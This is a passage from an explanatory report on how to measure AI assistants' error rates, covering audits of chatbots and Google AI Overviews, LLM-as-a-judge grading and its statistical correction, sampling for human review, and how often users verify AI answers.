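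*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, gives those last two percentages as shares of all overviews, not just correct ones, for the 158 questions that produced usable results in both rounds. On that reading, the unsupported share of correct answers rose from 42% (37/89) to 60% (56/94). The increase is close to 20 points on either reading, too large to attribute to chance, but it rests on far fewer searches than the headline number suggests. In a larger set of 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3, 39% were both correct and fully supported.

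Oumi counted an overview as correct if it got the fact in the question right, but as fully supported only if every claim in it matched the cited sources. Oumi compared the claims with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and Webb acknowledges that Google may have drawn on other parts of those pages. A reader who read the whole page might therefore find support for some of the claims that Oumi labelled unsupported.

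### Chosen questions and real traffic

The audits that produced the 45% and Oumi's 9% differ in almost every respect that could affect the result, so the figures are weak evidence that AI Overviews are far more reliable than chatbots.

| | Broadcasters | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Four chatbots, free versions | Google's AI Overviews |
| Questions | 30 on current news, in 14 languages | 4,326 with one fixed answer each |
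| What counts as a failure | A significant issue on any of five criteria | The wrong answer to the question |
| Graders | Journalists | A language model |
| Result | 45% | 15%, then 9% |

The figures for accuracy alone, 20% and 9%, are also hard to compare, because the journalists judged everything in an answer and Oumi judged one fact. The broadcasters considered including AI Overviews but found that Google often didn't show them for current news.

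Neither audit measured an error rate on real traffic. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set that OpenAI built to test models' factual knowledge. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) describes the rules for choosing them. Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had to have answered it falsely. The last rule selects hard questions, which pushes the error rate up. But the rule about unchanging answers probably pushes it down, since outdated information was one of the most common faults in the broadcasters' audit. These results don't show whether AI Overviews are wrong in more or less than 9% of ordinary searches.

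The broadcasters started with questions their audiences had typed into search engines, which is closer to real use. From a long list, they kept the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had covered. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better material than usual. The broadcasters also gave every question equal weight. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If people ask both equally often, the average is 28.5%. If they ask about the World Cup nine times as often, the average is 12.9% (0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 48%), even though the answers are the same.

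News coverage of the Oumi audit often ignored this distinction. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the New York Times' calculation that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and an error rate of one in ten would make 57 million of those wrong. The calculation assumes that people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions and that every search produces an AI Overview, which Ortiz points out is untrue. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026) goes further and gives the error rate as 9–15% of "search results".

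Google made the same objection. Its spokesperson told Ortiz that the study had "serious holes" because the benchmark is full of errors and doesn't reflect what people search for, and because one AI graded another. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called the point about real searches "somewhat valid" but considered outside tests essential.

Errors in the answer key matter more than Oumi's reply suggests. If the key is wrong and the overview is right, the grader records an error that never happened. Google prefers a fact-checked version containing about a quarter of the questions. Webb responds that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%. Three points is small relative to a model's overall score, but it would be a third of a 9% error rate. Google could settle much of the argument by grading a random sample of its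 own traffic and publishing the result. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

Everyone in these disputes has an interest in the outcome. Google has a product to defend, and Oumi sells tools for building models like the one it used as a grader. The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. These interests are a good reason for auditors to publish their questions, answers and grades so that others can regrade the answers.

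### Comparing one round with the next

The BBC had run a smaller version of the audit in December 2024, so it could compare its own results across the two. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Chance would rarely produce a 14-point drop in samples this size. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to free versions in the second, which if anything should have made the results worse. But the second set of questions probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants struggle with, because 22 organisations had to agree on the questions well in advance. The assistants may well have improved, but nobody knows how much of the 14 points is due to easier questions.

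NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, audits ten chatbots every month by asking them about provably false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the 18% is a share of all questions, as NewsGuard's wording suggests, the chatbots repeated false claims in 26% of the answers they gave in August 2024 (18/69). About half of the apparent deterioration, from 18% to 26%, would then come from chatbots answering questions they used to decline.

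The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have run another round since. Oumi also appears to have run only two rounds. Google has since launched newer models, including Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, so the 91% figure may no longer apply to its AI Overviews.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a planned series, is the closest thing to a continuing outside audit. Staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand, scoring timeliness and consistency separately from factuality. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking daily helps because a single answer may be unusually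 good or bad. According to The Decoder, even identical searches seconds apart can produce different AI Overviews.

### When human graders disagree

The share of answers that journalists judged to have a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each group graded about 120 answers to the shared questions, so if they had all applied the same standard to equally good answers, nearly all the results should have fallen between about 36% and 54%. The assistants may be worse in some languages. DW and the other broadcasters also think it likely that some groups were stricter than others, despite shared briefings and examples. To separate the two explanations, journalists from different organisations would have to grade the same answers.

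When two people do grade the same answers, the obvious measure is how often they agree, but it can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two reviewers grade 400 answers, each marks 20 as wrong, and only ten of those are the same. They both mark ten answers wrong and 370 right, so they agree on 380 of 400, or 95%. Yet each rejects half of the other's errors. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

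kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A team with this result should rewrite its grading rules before grading more answers, because a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without resolving the reviewers' disagreement about which answers are correct.

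Careful human grading is also slow. Some of the journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check, partly because its links didn't lead to useful pages. At two hours each, a sample of 400 answers would take one person 20 working weeks. This is the main reason companies use language models as graders.

### Language models as graders

A model grader reads the question and the answer, often with a reference answer or the cited source, and returns a verdict, a method researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. It costs little enough to run on all traffic, but the verdicts have systematic faults. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), they depend on how the instruction is worded, the order in which answers appear and the grader's own knowledge. For example, a grader whose knowledge ends in early 2025 might approve "Olaf Scholz" as the name of Germany's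 Chancellor because its information is as outdated as the assistant's. Most existing evaluation software nevertheless treats the verdicts as the truth or applies only rough corrections.

Recent figures for how often AI graders agree with people vary widely. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same chatbot answer as a person in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. People's preferences are inconsistent, so even an excellent grader could not reach 100%. In *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI adjusted its model graders until they agreed with an expert consensus on news answers 86% of the time. If Forum AI measured agreement on the same answers it used to adjust the graders, agreement on new answers would probably be lower.

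A percentage like this also hides which mistakes the grader makes. If 5% of answers are wrong, a grader that approves everything is right 95% of the time and completely useless. Two separate numbers are more informative:

- Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the grader flags as wrong.
- Specificity is the share of right answers that the grader passes.

A grader that approves everything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends evaluating model graders by the average of the two. This grader would score 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

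To measure sensitivity and specificity, a team needs answers that people have graded. Getting the same result from two runs of the model is no substitute. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines statistics that require no human labels and concludes that none of them describes the grader's quality. Assessing the grader requires either trusted labels or tests with differently worded instructions.

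Oumi checked its graders by hand, but on only a few cases. On 25 accurate overviews, Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives for the model that judged support. Since 3% of 25 overviews is less than one overview, the percentages presumably refer to claims, of which 25 overviews contain about 75. Finding no mistakes in 75 claims is still consistent with a true error rate of about 4%. If the grader wrongly rejected 4% of supported claims, it would mislabel about 11% of fully supported overviews with three claims each (1 − 0.96³), because errors add up across claims. That is too little to account for the 56%, but more than a reader would expect from the reported 0%.

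### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A team that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true error rate from the flagged rate. Rogan and Gladen published this method for medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the share of correct answers rather than the error rate, so their sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa.

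Let p be the true error rate. The grader flags two kinds of answers: wrong ones that it catches and right ones that it mistakes for wrong. So

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

flagged rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and therefore

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

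Suppose a model grades all of a week's 100,000 answers and flags 8%. Its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.96. Then

p = (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04/0.76 = 5.3%.

The grader flags 8,000 answers. About 4,210 are wrong and 3,790 are right, so nearly half of the flags are false alarms, even though the grader flags only one right answer in 25. It also misses about 1,050 wrong answers.

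The correction is only as good as the two numbers behind it. A supplier may update the grading model, or the assistant may start making subtler mistakes. Suppose that sensitivity slips from 0.80 to 0.60 and nobody notices. The assistant still gets 5.3% of its answers wrong, but the grader now flags only 6.9%, and the old formula turns this into

(0.0695 + 0.96 − 1) / 0.76 = 3.9%.

The team would report that errors had fallen by about a quarter even though the assistant had not changed. A much smaller drop in specificity distorts the estimate more. If specificity fell from 0.96 to 0.94 while sensitivity stayed at 0.80, the formula would give an error rate of 7.8%. As with Pinterest's labels, false alarms matter most when errors are rare, and here there are about 18 right answers for every wrong one.

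Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, and their uncertainty carries over into the result. Lee and colleagues give a formula for it. Writing f for the flagged rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, n for the number of answers the model grades, and m₁ and m₀ for the wrong and right answers in the human-graded calibration set:

standard error = √(f(1 − f)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀) / (Se + Sp − 1)

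Suppose the team calibrates the model grader on 400 random answers, of which 21 are wrong. The standard error of the estimated error rate is then about 1.4 percentage points. Counting the errors in those 400 answers without using the model would give a standard error of 1.1 points, so for a single week, model grading makes the estimate less precise.

The method becomes attractive when the team reuses the calibration, because later weeks need no human grading. Comparisons between weeks can also be quite precise, since the same calibration error affects every week. But reusing the calibration relies on the grader behaving the same way throughout. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B to grade the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

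Fiedler measures a grader's quality by J, the denominator of the correction, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when grading Gemma's, which is hardly better than guessing. Gemma 4 showed a similar gap, with 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma's, so the gap is not simply due to models favouring answers from their own family. The differences were much smaller in maths. In biology, using the same calibration for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

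A company that replaces the model behind its assistant faces the same problem. It most wants to compare error rates just before and just after the switch, which is when an old calibration is least reliable. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting such a comparison, but this requires new human grades, which eliminates much of the expected saving.

### Combining model grades with human ones

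Prediction-powered inference avoids much of this difficulty by using human grades for the estimate itself and model grades only to sharpen it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and refined it in 2024 as PPI++. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. For the assistant with 100,000 answers a week, it works as follows:

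1. The model grades all 100,000 answers and flags 8.0%.
2. People grade a random sample of 400 of the same answers and find 20 wrong, or 5.0%.
3. The team looks up the model's verdicts on those 400. It flagged 34, or 8.5%: 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 18 of the 380 right ones.
4. The sample contains slightly more flagged answers than the traffic as a whole, so it probably contains slightly more wrong answers too. The team lowers its estimate a little to allow for this.

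In the form that Fiedler gives, adapted to errors, the estimate is

error rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in all traffic − flagged rate in the sample).

The number λ sets how strongly the team relies on the model. The original method uses λ = 1, which gives 5.0% + (8.0% − 8.5%) = 4.5%. With a grader that raises this many false alarms, that is too much trust: the standard error is 1.16 points, compared with 1.09 for the human grades alone. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. When traffic is much larger than the sample, that is the covariance between human and model grades divided by the variance of the model grades, or 0.46 in this example. The estimate becomes

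5.0% + 0.46 × (8.0% − 8.5%) = 4.8%,

with a standard error of 0.88 points. The team would have needed about 610 human grades to reach that precision without the model, so the model has saved it about 210.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt showed in "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data" (2025) that if an AI grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, correcting its verdicts with human labels can at best halve the number of labels required. That is a useful saving, but companies would still need human graders.

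The main advantage of this method over a reused calibration is that the estimate does not drift towards 3.9% when the grader deteriorates. If the grader's sensitivity falls to 0.60, the next human sample contains more wrong answers that the grader passed, λ decreases, and the estimate relies more heavily on the human grades, which makes it less precise.

This protection depends on drawing the human sample at random from the same traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the method can give biased results when the sample and the traffic differ, for example if the sample dates from last month and this month's users ask far more tax questions. The correction with sensitivity and specificity can still work after such a shift if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on tax questions as on everything else. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that the team fixes its sampling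 plan in advance. A team that chooses which answers to grade next based on its latest results needs one of the newer versions designed for that.

### Reviewing only what the model flags

Many organisations want to fix errors as well as count them, and having experts read hundreds of good answers seems wasteful. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-tier system for hospitals. Model graders and other automatic checks screen outputs frequently and cheaply, and people review the flagged cases. Kellogg and colleagues add that the model graders also need validation and continuing oversight.

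The second tier cannot provide that oversight if people see only flagged cases. With the 5.3% error rate from earlier, the reviewers would see the following each week before and after the grader's sensitivity slipped:

| | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged for review | 8,000 | 6,950 |
| Wrong answers among them | 4,210 | 3,160 |
| Wrong answers that nobody reviews | 1,050 | 2,100 |

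After the slip, reviewers have less work and find a quarter fewer errors. To them, the assistant appears to have improved, but twice as many wrong answers go undetected. Reviewing the flagged cases more carefully would not help, because the undetected errors are not among them.

The broadcasters' quality checks had a similar weakness. Project teams rechecked the significant issues that journalists had recorded, to confirm that the evidence was clear and the classification right. They describe no equivalent check of the answers that journalists had passed. Such a process removes false alarms but finds few missed errors, so it tends to lower the number of issues counted.

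The remedy is to have people grade a random sample of unflagged answers too. Suppose reviewers take 100 of the flagged answers and 300 of the unflagged ones, both at random. About 53% of the first group and 1.1% of the second will be wrong. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives

0.08 × 52.6% + 0.92 × 1.14% = 5.3%.

The standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 for a simple random sample of 400. The model's flags therefore help decide which answers people should check, as long as people check both flagged and unflagged ones. The same 400 grades would also provide a new estimate of the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

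The unflagged sample can take several weeks to reveal a drop in sensitivity. When sensitivity drops, the error rate among unflagged answers rises from 1.1% to 2.3%, so reviewers would expect about seven errors in a week's sample of 300 instead of three or four. That difference could easily be chance. Over four weeks they would expect about 27 errors instead of 14, a difference much less likely to be chance.

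Reviewers shouldn't know which answers the model has flagged. Kellogg and colleagues warn of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's judgement. A reviewer who sees a flag may look for a reason to confirm it. If the team shuffles flagged and unflagged answers into one queue and hides the model's verdicts, the human grades stay independent of the model.

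## How often users check their answers

A grader usually reaches an answer days after somebody has read it. The user is often the only person who can check it before acting on it. The verification rate is the share of answers that users check by some observable or reported act:

verification rate = answers checked by a stated act / all answers in a stated population.

It doesn't show whether the checks find errors, but a team can't estimate how many errors get past its users without it.

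### What goes into the fraction

Readers can interpret the rate only if the team states which act counts as checking and which answers and users it includes. In the earlier example, users opened a linked source for 8,000 of a week's 100,000 answers, or 8%. If only 60,000 of those answers contained a link, users opened a source for 13.3% of the answers that offered one. If the 100,000 answers went to 25,000 people, and 6,000 of them opened at least one source that week, then 24% of users checked an answer.

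The two rates can move in opposite directions. If the company adds links to another 20,000 answers a week and users then open a source for a total of 10,000, the rate for all answers rises from 8% to 10%, while the rate for answers with links falls from 13.3% to 12.5%.

The share of users who check at least once also depends on the length of the period. Someone who asks four questions a week and checks one answer in ten, at random, has a 34% chance of checking something in one week and an 81% chance in four weeks. A monthly figure would be much higher than a weekly one even if people's habits stayed the same.

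*The Decision to Verify* (2026) shows how much these versions can differ. In its experiment, 199 people each answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of these, 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page (anything except a chatbot or an AI summary) for every question, 54 did so for only some questions, and 63 never did. So 41% of people always checked, 68% checked at least once, and participants checked between 46% and 64% of all answers. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because participants had a web search button under each answer, earned a small bonus for accuracy and knew about the extension. The split matters when reading an average, because a rate of 50% could mean that everyone checks half of their answers, or that half the users check everything and the rest check nothing.

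The measured rate also depends on which acts count as checking. According to *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of students who used a language model for an assignment reported verifying its output in at least one way. The options included reasoning through the answer by hand, testing it, and searching the web. If thinking about an answer counts as checking it, nearly everyone checks, but usage logs cannot confirm that this thinking took place.

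Denominators sometimes change within a single set of results. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) gives the rate of no verification as 12.2% for students' individual assignments and 32.6% for team assignments, and describes the change as a rise of 25.2 percentage points, although the two figures differ by only 20.4. This is probably because students could tick several methods. The four shares for individual work (69.9%, 54.6%, 28.1% and 12.2%) add up to 164.8%, and 12.2/164.8 is 7.4%, exactly the starting point needed for a 25.2-point rise to 32.6%. The 12.2% therefore seems to be a share of students and the 32.6% a share of all ticks. There are at least as many ticks as students, so at least 32.6% of students didn't check their team work. Checking did fall, possibly by more than the 20.4-point gap between the published percentages.

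Teams have four main instruments for measuring the rate, and each one misses a different kind of checking.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Any act that people remember, including asking a colleague | How often they really do it |
| Clicks on sources | Opening a page that the answer cites | Searches in another tab, and whether the user read the page |
| Classifiers run over conversations | Doubts and requests for evidence that users type into the chat | Everything outside the chat |
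| Logs of edits, tests and approvals | Changes and sign-offs in the finished work | Careful reading that changes nothing |

### What people say they do

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults through the polling company YouGov, all of whom used an AI system at least once a month. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) is a qualitative study in which participants described their own habits. There are also two commercial surveys. Clear Spark Digital, which sells publicity services, issued *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) as a press release, and *AI chatbots* (2026) comes from F-Secure, which sells security software.

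| Survey | Respondents | Most frequent checkers | Least frequent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | US monthly users, May 2025 | 1.4% always | 3.9% never |
| *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* | Study participants | 38% always | 11% not at all |
| Clear Spark Digital (commercial) | US users, April 2026 | 17.4% always | about 12% rarely or never |
| F-Secure (commercial) | US and UK users, April 2026 | 29.9% regularly | 35.5% rarely or never |

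The share of respondents who "always" check runs from 1.4% to 38% across surveys. Habits can't differ that much from one survey to another, so most of the spread must come from the questions and the samples. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven steps, from looking something up online to talking to an expert. Someone who always searches the web but never calls an expert presumably fell into the middle group, which held 94.7% of the sample. Clear Spark Digital recruited its respondents on Prolific, a platform where people take paid online studies, and only 2.4% of them had never used an AI tool to find information. F-Secure describes its 35.5% both as people who rarely or never check answers and as people who rarely or never check answers that sound confident, which are a narrower set.

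The surveys also disagree about how common particular ways of checking are. In Clear Spark Digital's survey, 41% of AI users said they verify by asking the same tool a follow-up question, compared with about one in five of the people who check in F-Secure's survey. A team has to decide whether to count this as verification, because the second answer comes from the same model and may repeat the mistake. Searching online was the most popular method in both surveys, with 72% choosing Google in Clear Spark Digital's and 76.8% saying they search online in F-Secure's.

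People also have a reason to overstate how much they check. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5% of respondents said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, and few people like to admit neglecting a responsibility. Surveys are a reasonable way to learn which kinds of checking people do, and repeating a question can reveal a trend, but the rates people report are unreliable.

### Clicks on sources

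Clicks on links are easy to count, and click rates are usually low. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. People clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to search pages that had one.

Pew counted a click on a cited source when the next address a person visited matched one of the first three links in the summary, so it missed clicks on later links. It collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so some probably differed from what people had seen. On another 8% of visits, people opened an ordinary search result from the same page. Some of them were probably checking the summary, but the 1% figure for clicks on cited sources doesn't include them.

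A UK survey appears to contradict Pew. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports research by Ipsos for AOP, a trade body for online publishers that has an interest in clicks. In the survey, 34% of people said they would click at least one media link after a Google search with an AI summary, and 26% said they would after a ChatGPT answer. Stated intentions are often optimistic, but the survey also counts people, while Pew counts visits. If 34% of users click a link once in every 34 visits and the rest never do, 1% of visits lead to a click.

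Readers can easily make the same mistake with the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. It is tempting to conclude that 96% of chatbot users seldom look at the source. But the 4% is a share of everyone in the survey, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news at all. Among those users the share is

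4/9 = 44%,

or a little over two in five. Because both figures are rounded, the true ratio could lie anywhere from 37% (3.5/9.5) to 53% (4.5/8.5). The Reuters Institute used the full sample deliberately, to compare how much traffic each route sends to publishers, and it explains this next to the charts. For that purpose 4% is the right number. For a verification rate it is off by a factor of ten or so.

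The 44% counts people rather than answers, relies on their memory, and can include clicks made for reasons other than checking, so even this figure doesn't show how often users check answers. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail. But this group was more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) includes a small study of nine chatbots that recorded how 12 students used references while judging whether answers were accurate. Engagement was highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The paper's main text doesn't specify what these are percentages of, which makes a large difference. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average in a separate test, so clicking 12% of references would mean opening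 roughly one per answer, while clicking something in 12% of answers would mean opening a source for about one answer in eight.

In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot supplied links with its answers, but those links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Participants did nearly all their checking in other ways, mainly by searching, so a deployer that counted only clicks on its own links would have missed it. The search button under each answer encouraged this, but in the surveys too, most people who check say they search the web.

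### Classifiers run over conversations

A chatbot company can use a language model to identify conversations in which users question what they are told. The largest published example is Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (February 2026). Anthropic started from a list of 24 behaviours that it considers signs of skilful AI use, 11 of which are visible in a chat. It used its model Claude Sonnet 4 to run a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the 11 on 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from 20 to 26 January, all with several exchanges each.

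Three of the behaviours involve doubting the answers. Users were less likely to show each of these in the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced an artifact (Anthropic's term for output such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool).

| Behaviour | All conversations | With an artifact | Without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks facts and claims that matter | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 points |
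| Questions reasoning that doesn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 points |
| Notices missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) With samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation for any of them.

ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) reported the second difference as a rate. The article also stated that only 5.2% of users identify missing context. The rates for conversations with artifacts were 13% and 15.8%, so the article understated them by factors of four and three. It also reported shares of conversations as shares of users, although one person can have many conversations.

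The index doesn't establish that people check finished-looking work less. Anthropic suggests that polished output may seem not to need questioning, but it also offers two other explanations. Facts may matter less in these tasks, as when somebody designs a screen layout, or users may check the work where Anthropic can't observe it, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The last explanation is especially plausible for code, since running a program is a better check than asking the chatbot about it. A classifier mostly records challenges that users make in the chat, so it can't record the web searches that most people in the surveys say they rely on.

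Several features of the index make 8.7% a poor estimate of how many answers people check:

- The unit is the conversation. If every conversation contained ten answers and each person who checked facts did so once, the rate per answer would be 0.87%.
- Anthropic filtered out greetings, chitchat and other slight exchanges. People who ask one question and leave are missing too, and they may be the majority on a customer service assistant.
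- The mix of conversations affects the total. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations where they refined the work over several turns and in 3.2% of the others. The first kind made up 85.7% of the sample. If that fell to 70%, the overall rate would drop from 15.8% to 13.5% with no change in either group.
- A better model gives users fewer faulty arguments to question, so the second rate in the table could fall because Claude had improved.

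The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic reports similar rates from day to day and across six languages. This is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, and Anthropic describes no comparison with human labels. Suppose the classifier caught every conversation with a fact-check but wrongly flagged 3% of the others. By the correction used for model graders, the true rate would be (0.087 − 0.03)/0.97, or 5.9%. The index is still useful as a baseline if Anthropic repeats it with the same classifiers and filter.

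### Edits, tests and approvals

Some assistants write drafts that a person must accept before they are sent or applied, such as a reply to a customer or a change to a program. The software can then log whether the user edited the draft, ran a test or pressed "approve", even when the chat doesn't show it.

The share of answers that users edit is an unreliable measure of how many they check. Suppose staff at a company receive 1,000 draft replies, edit 300 and send 700 unchanged. Some of the edits only soften the tone, and staff checked some of the unchanged drafts carefully and found nothing wrong. The verification rate could be well above or well below 30%.

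Approvals are a worse measure of checking because they are often compulsory. If users must press the button to send a reply, the approval rate of sent replies is 100% whether or not anyone reads them. The time users take to approve a draft helps a little. An adult needs more than a minute to read 300 words, so approving a draft of that length after three seconds is good evidence that nobody checked it. A two-minute delay is only weak evidence of checking, since the user may have been doing something else. Logged times can therefore give an upper limit on the share of drafts that people read in full, but no lower limit.

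Test runs are the clearest of these signals. A programmer who runs the tests on generated code has checked it against something outside the model, and the tool can record the test run automatically.

### Comparing reports with logs

Few studies measure both how often people say they check answers and how often logs show those same people checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, along with AI answers that were right half the time. Participants could follow links in the answers or use a Google search panel on the page. After each question, they said which sources they had used.

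Participants who saw plain answers reported searching the internet for 48% of the questions the AI answered correctly and 57% of those it answered incorrectly. The log recorded a search for about 34% of questions. It covered only the built-in panel and missed searches in other tabs, so the third of reported searches that it didn't record may still have happened.

The figures for links suggest that exaggeration isn't the whole explanation. Participants reported using links for 48% to 54% of questions, and the log recorded clicks for about 56%, with an interval of 45% to 66%. People who overstate how often they search would probably overstate how often they use links too. Self-reports may be too high and logs too low, and the true search rate in this group is probably between 34% and the low fifties.

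The experiment also shows that a design change can move the verification rate. Another group saw the same answers with a diagram that split the reasoning into steps and gave each step an uncertainty score. The logged rate of link clicks was about 32% with the diagram, compared with 56% without it, and the rate of searches was 25%, compared with 34%. A company that launched this diagram and compared its verification rate with the previous month's would have seen a steep fall, even though the answers had not changed.

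### A specification for tracking the rate

A deployer can't measure all checking, but it can measure one kind in the same way every week. For the assistant with 100,000 answers, a written definition might look like this:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Act | The user opens at least one source cited in the answer within 24 hours. Repeated clicks on one answer count once. |
| Answers | All answers with at least one working link. The report also gives their share of all traffic. |
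| Users | Everyone except staff, test accounts and automated programs. |
| Period | Monday to Sunday, calculated on the following Tuesday. |
| Main figure | Answers with an opened source, divided by answers with a link. |
| Second figure | Among users who received at least five answers with links, the share who opened none. |
| Slices | Topic, with high-risk topics listed separately, and phone or computer. |
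| Change record | The date of every change to the layout, the number of links or the logging. |

The main figure should have a literal name, such as "source-open rate", so that nobody later quotes it as the share of answers that people check. The second figure is included because checking tends to be a personal habit, so the average can stay steady while the group of users who never check grows.

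When the team changes the layout, it should randomly assign users to the old or new version for a week or two. The difference in checking rates between the two groups estimates how much of any jump is due to the design, and the team can then start a new baseline.

A short survey can estimate how many checks the log doesn't record. The day after an answer, the assistant asks a random sample of users whether they checked that answer, and how. Users can recall one recent answer more easily than a general habit, and the results can be compared with the log because both cover individual answers. Suppose 500 people reply about answers with links. If 150 (30%) say they checked the answer, and 60 of those opened a cited source, clicks account for 40% of reported checks. If that share is similar every quarter, the weekly click figure is a fair guide to the trend in checking. If it falls to 20%, users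 have probably started checking in other ways, and a decline in clicks wouldn't mean they are checking less. The people who reply are likely to be more conscientious than those who don't, so the 30% is probably too high.

Check rates from small deployments need wide margins of error, because each person's choices tend to be similar. In the six-question experiment, the correlation between checks by the same person is about 0.7, assuming the middle group checked half of their answers on average. Suppose 100 hospital staff receive eight answers with links each and open a source for 13% of them. At that correlation, the formula for grouped samples given earlier shows that the 800 answers carry about as much information as 136 independent ones. The standard error is 2.9 percentage points, instead of the 1.2 points expected if all 800 were independent. The rate could drop by several points because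 a few nurses who check often are on holiday.

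## How many errors get past users

Spot-checks measure how often a system is wrong, and logs or surveys give a rough idea of how often users check its answers. An operator also needs the catch rate, which is the share of checked wrong answers that users recognise as wrong. These three figures together give an estimate of the uncaught error rate, the share of all answers that are wrong without the user recognising it.

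Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers in a week and 5,000 of them are wrong. Users check 60% of the answers, so they check about 3,000 of the wrong ones. With a catch rate of 70% they recognise 2,100 errors. The other 2,900 get through, or 2.9% of all answers. In general:

uncaught error rate = error rate × (1 − verification rate × catch rate).

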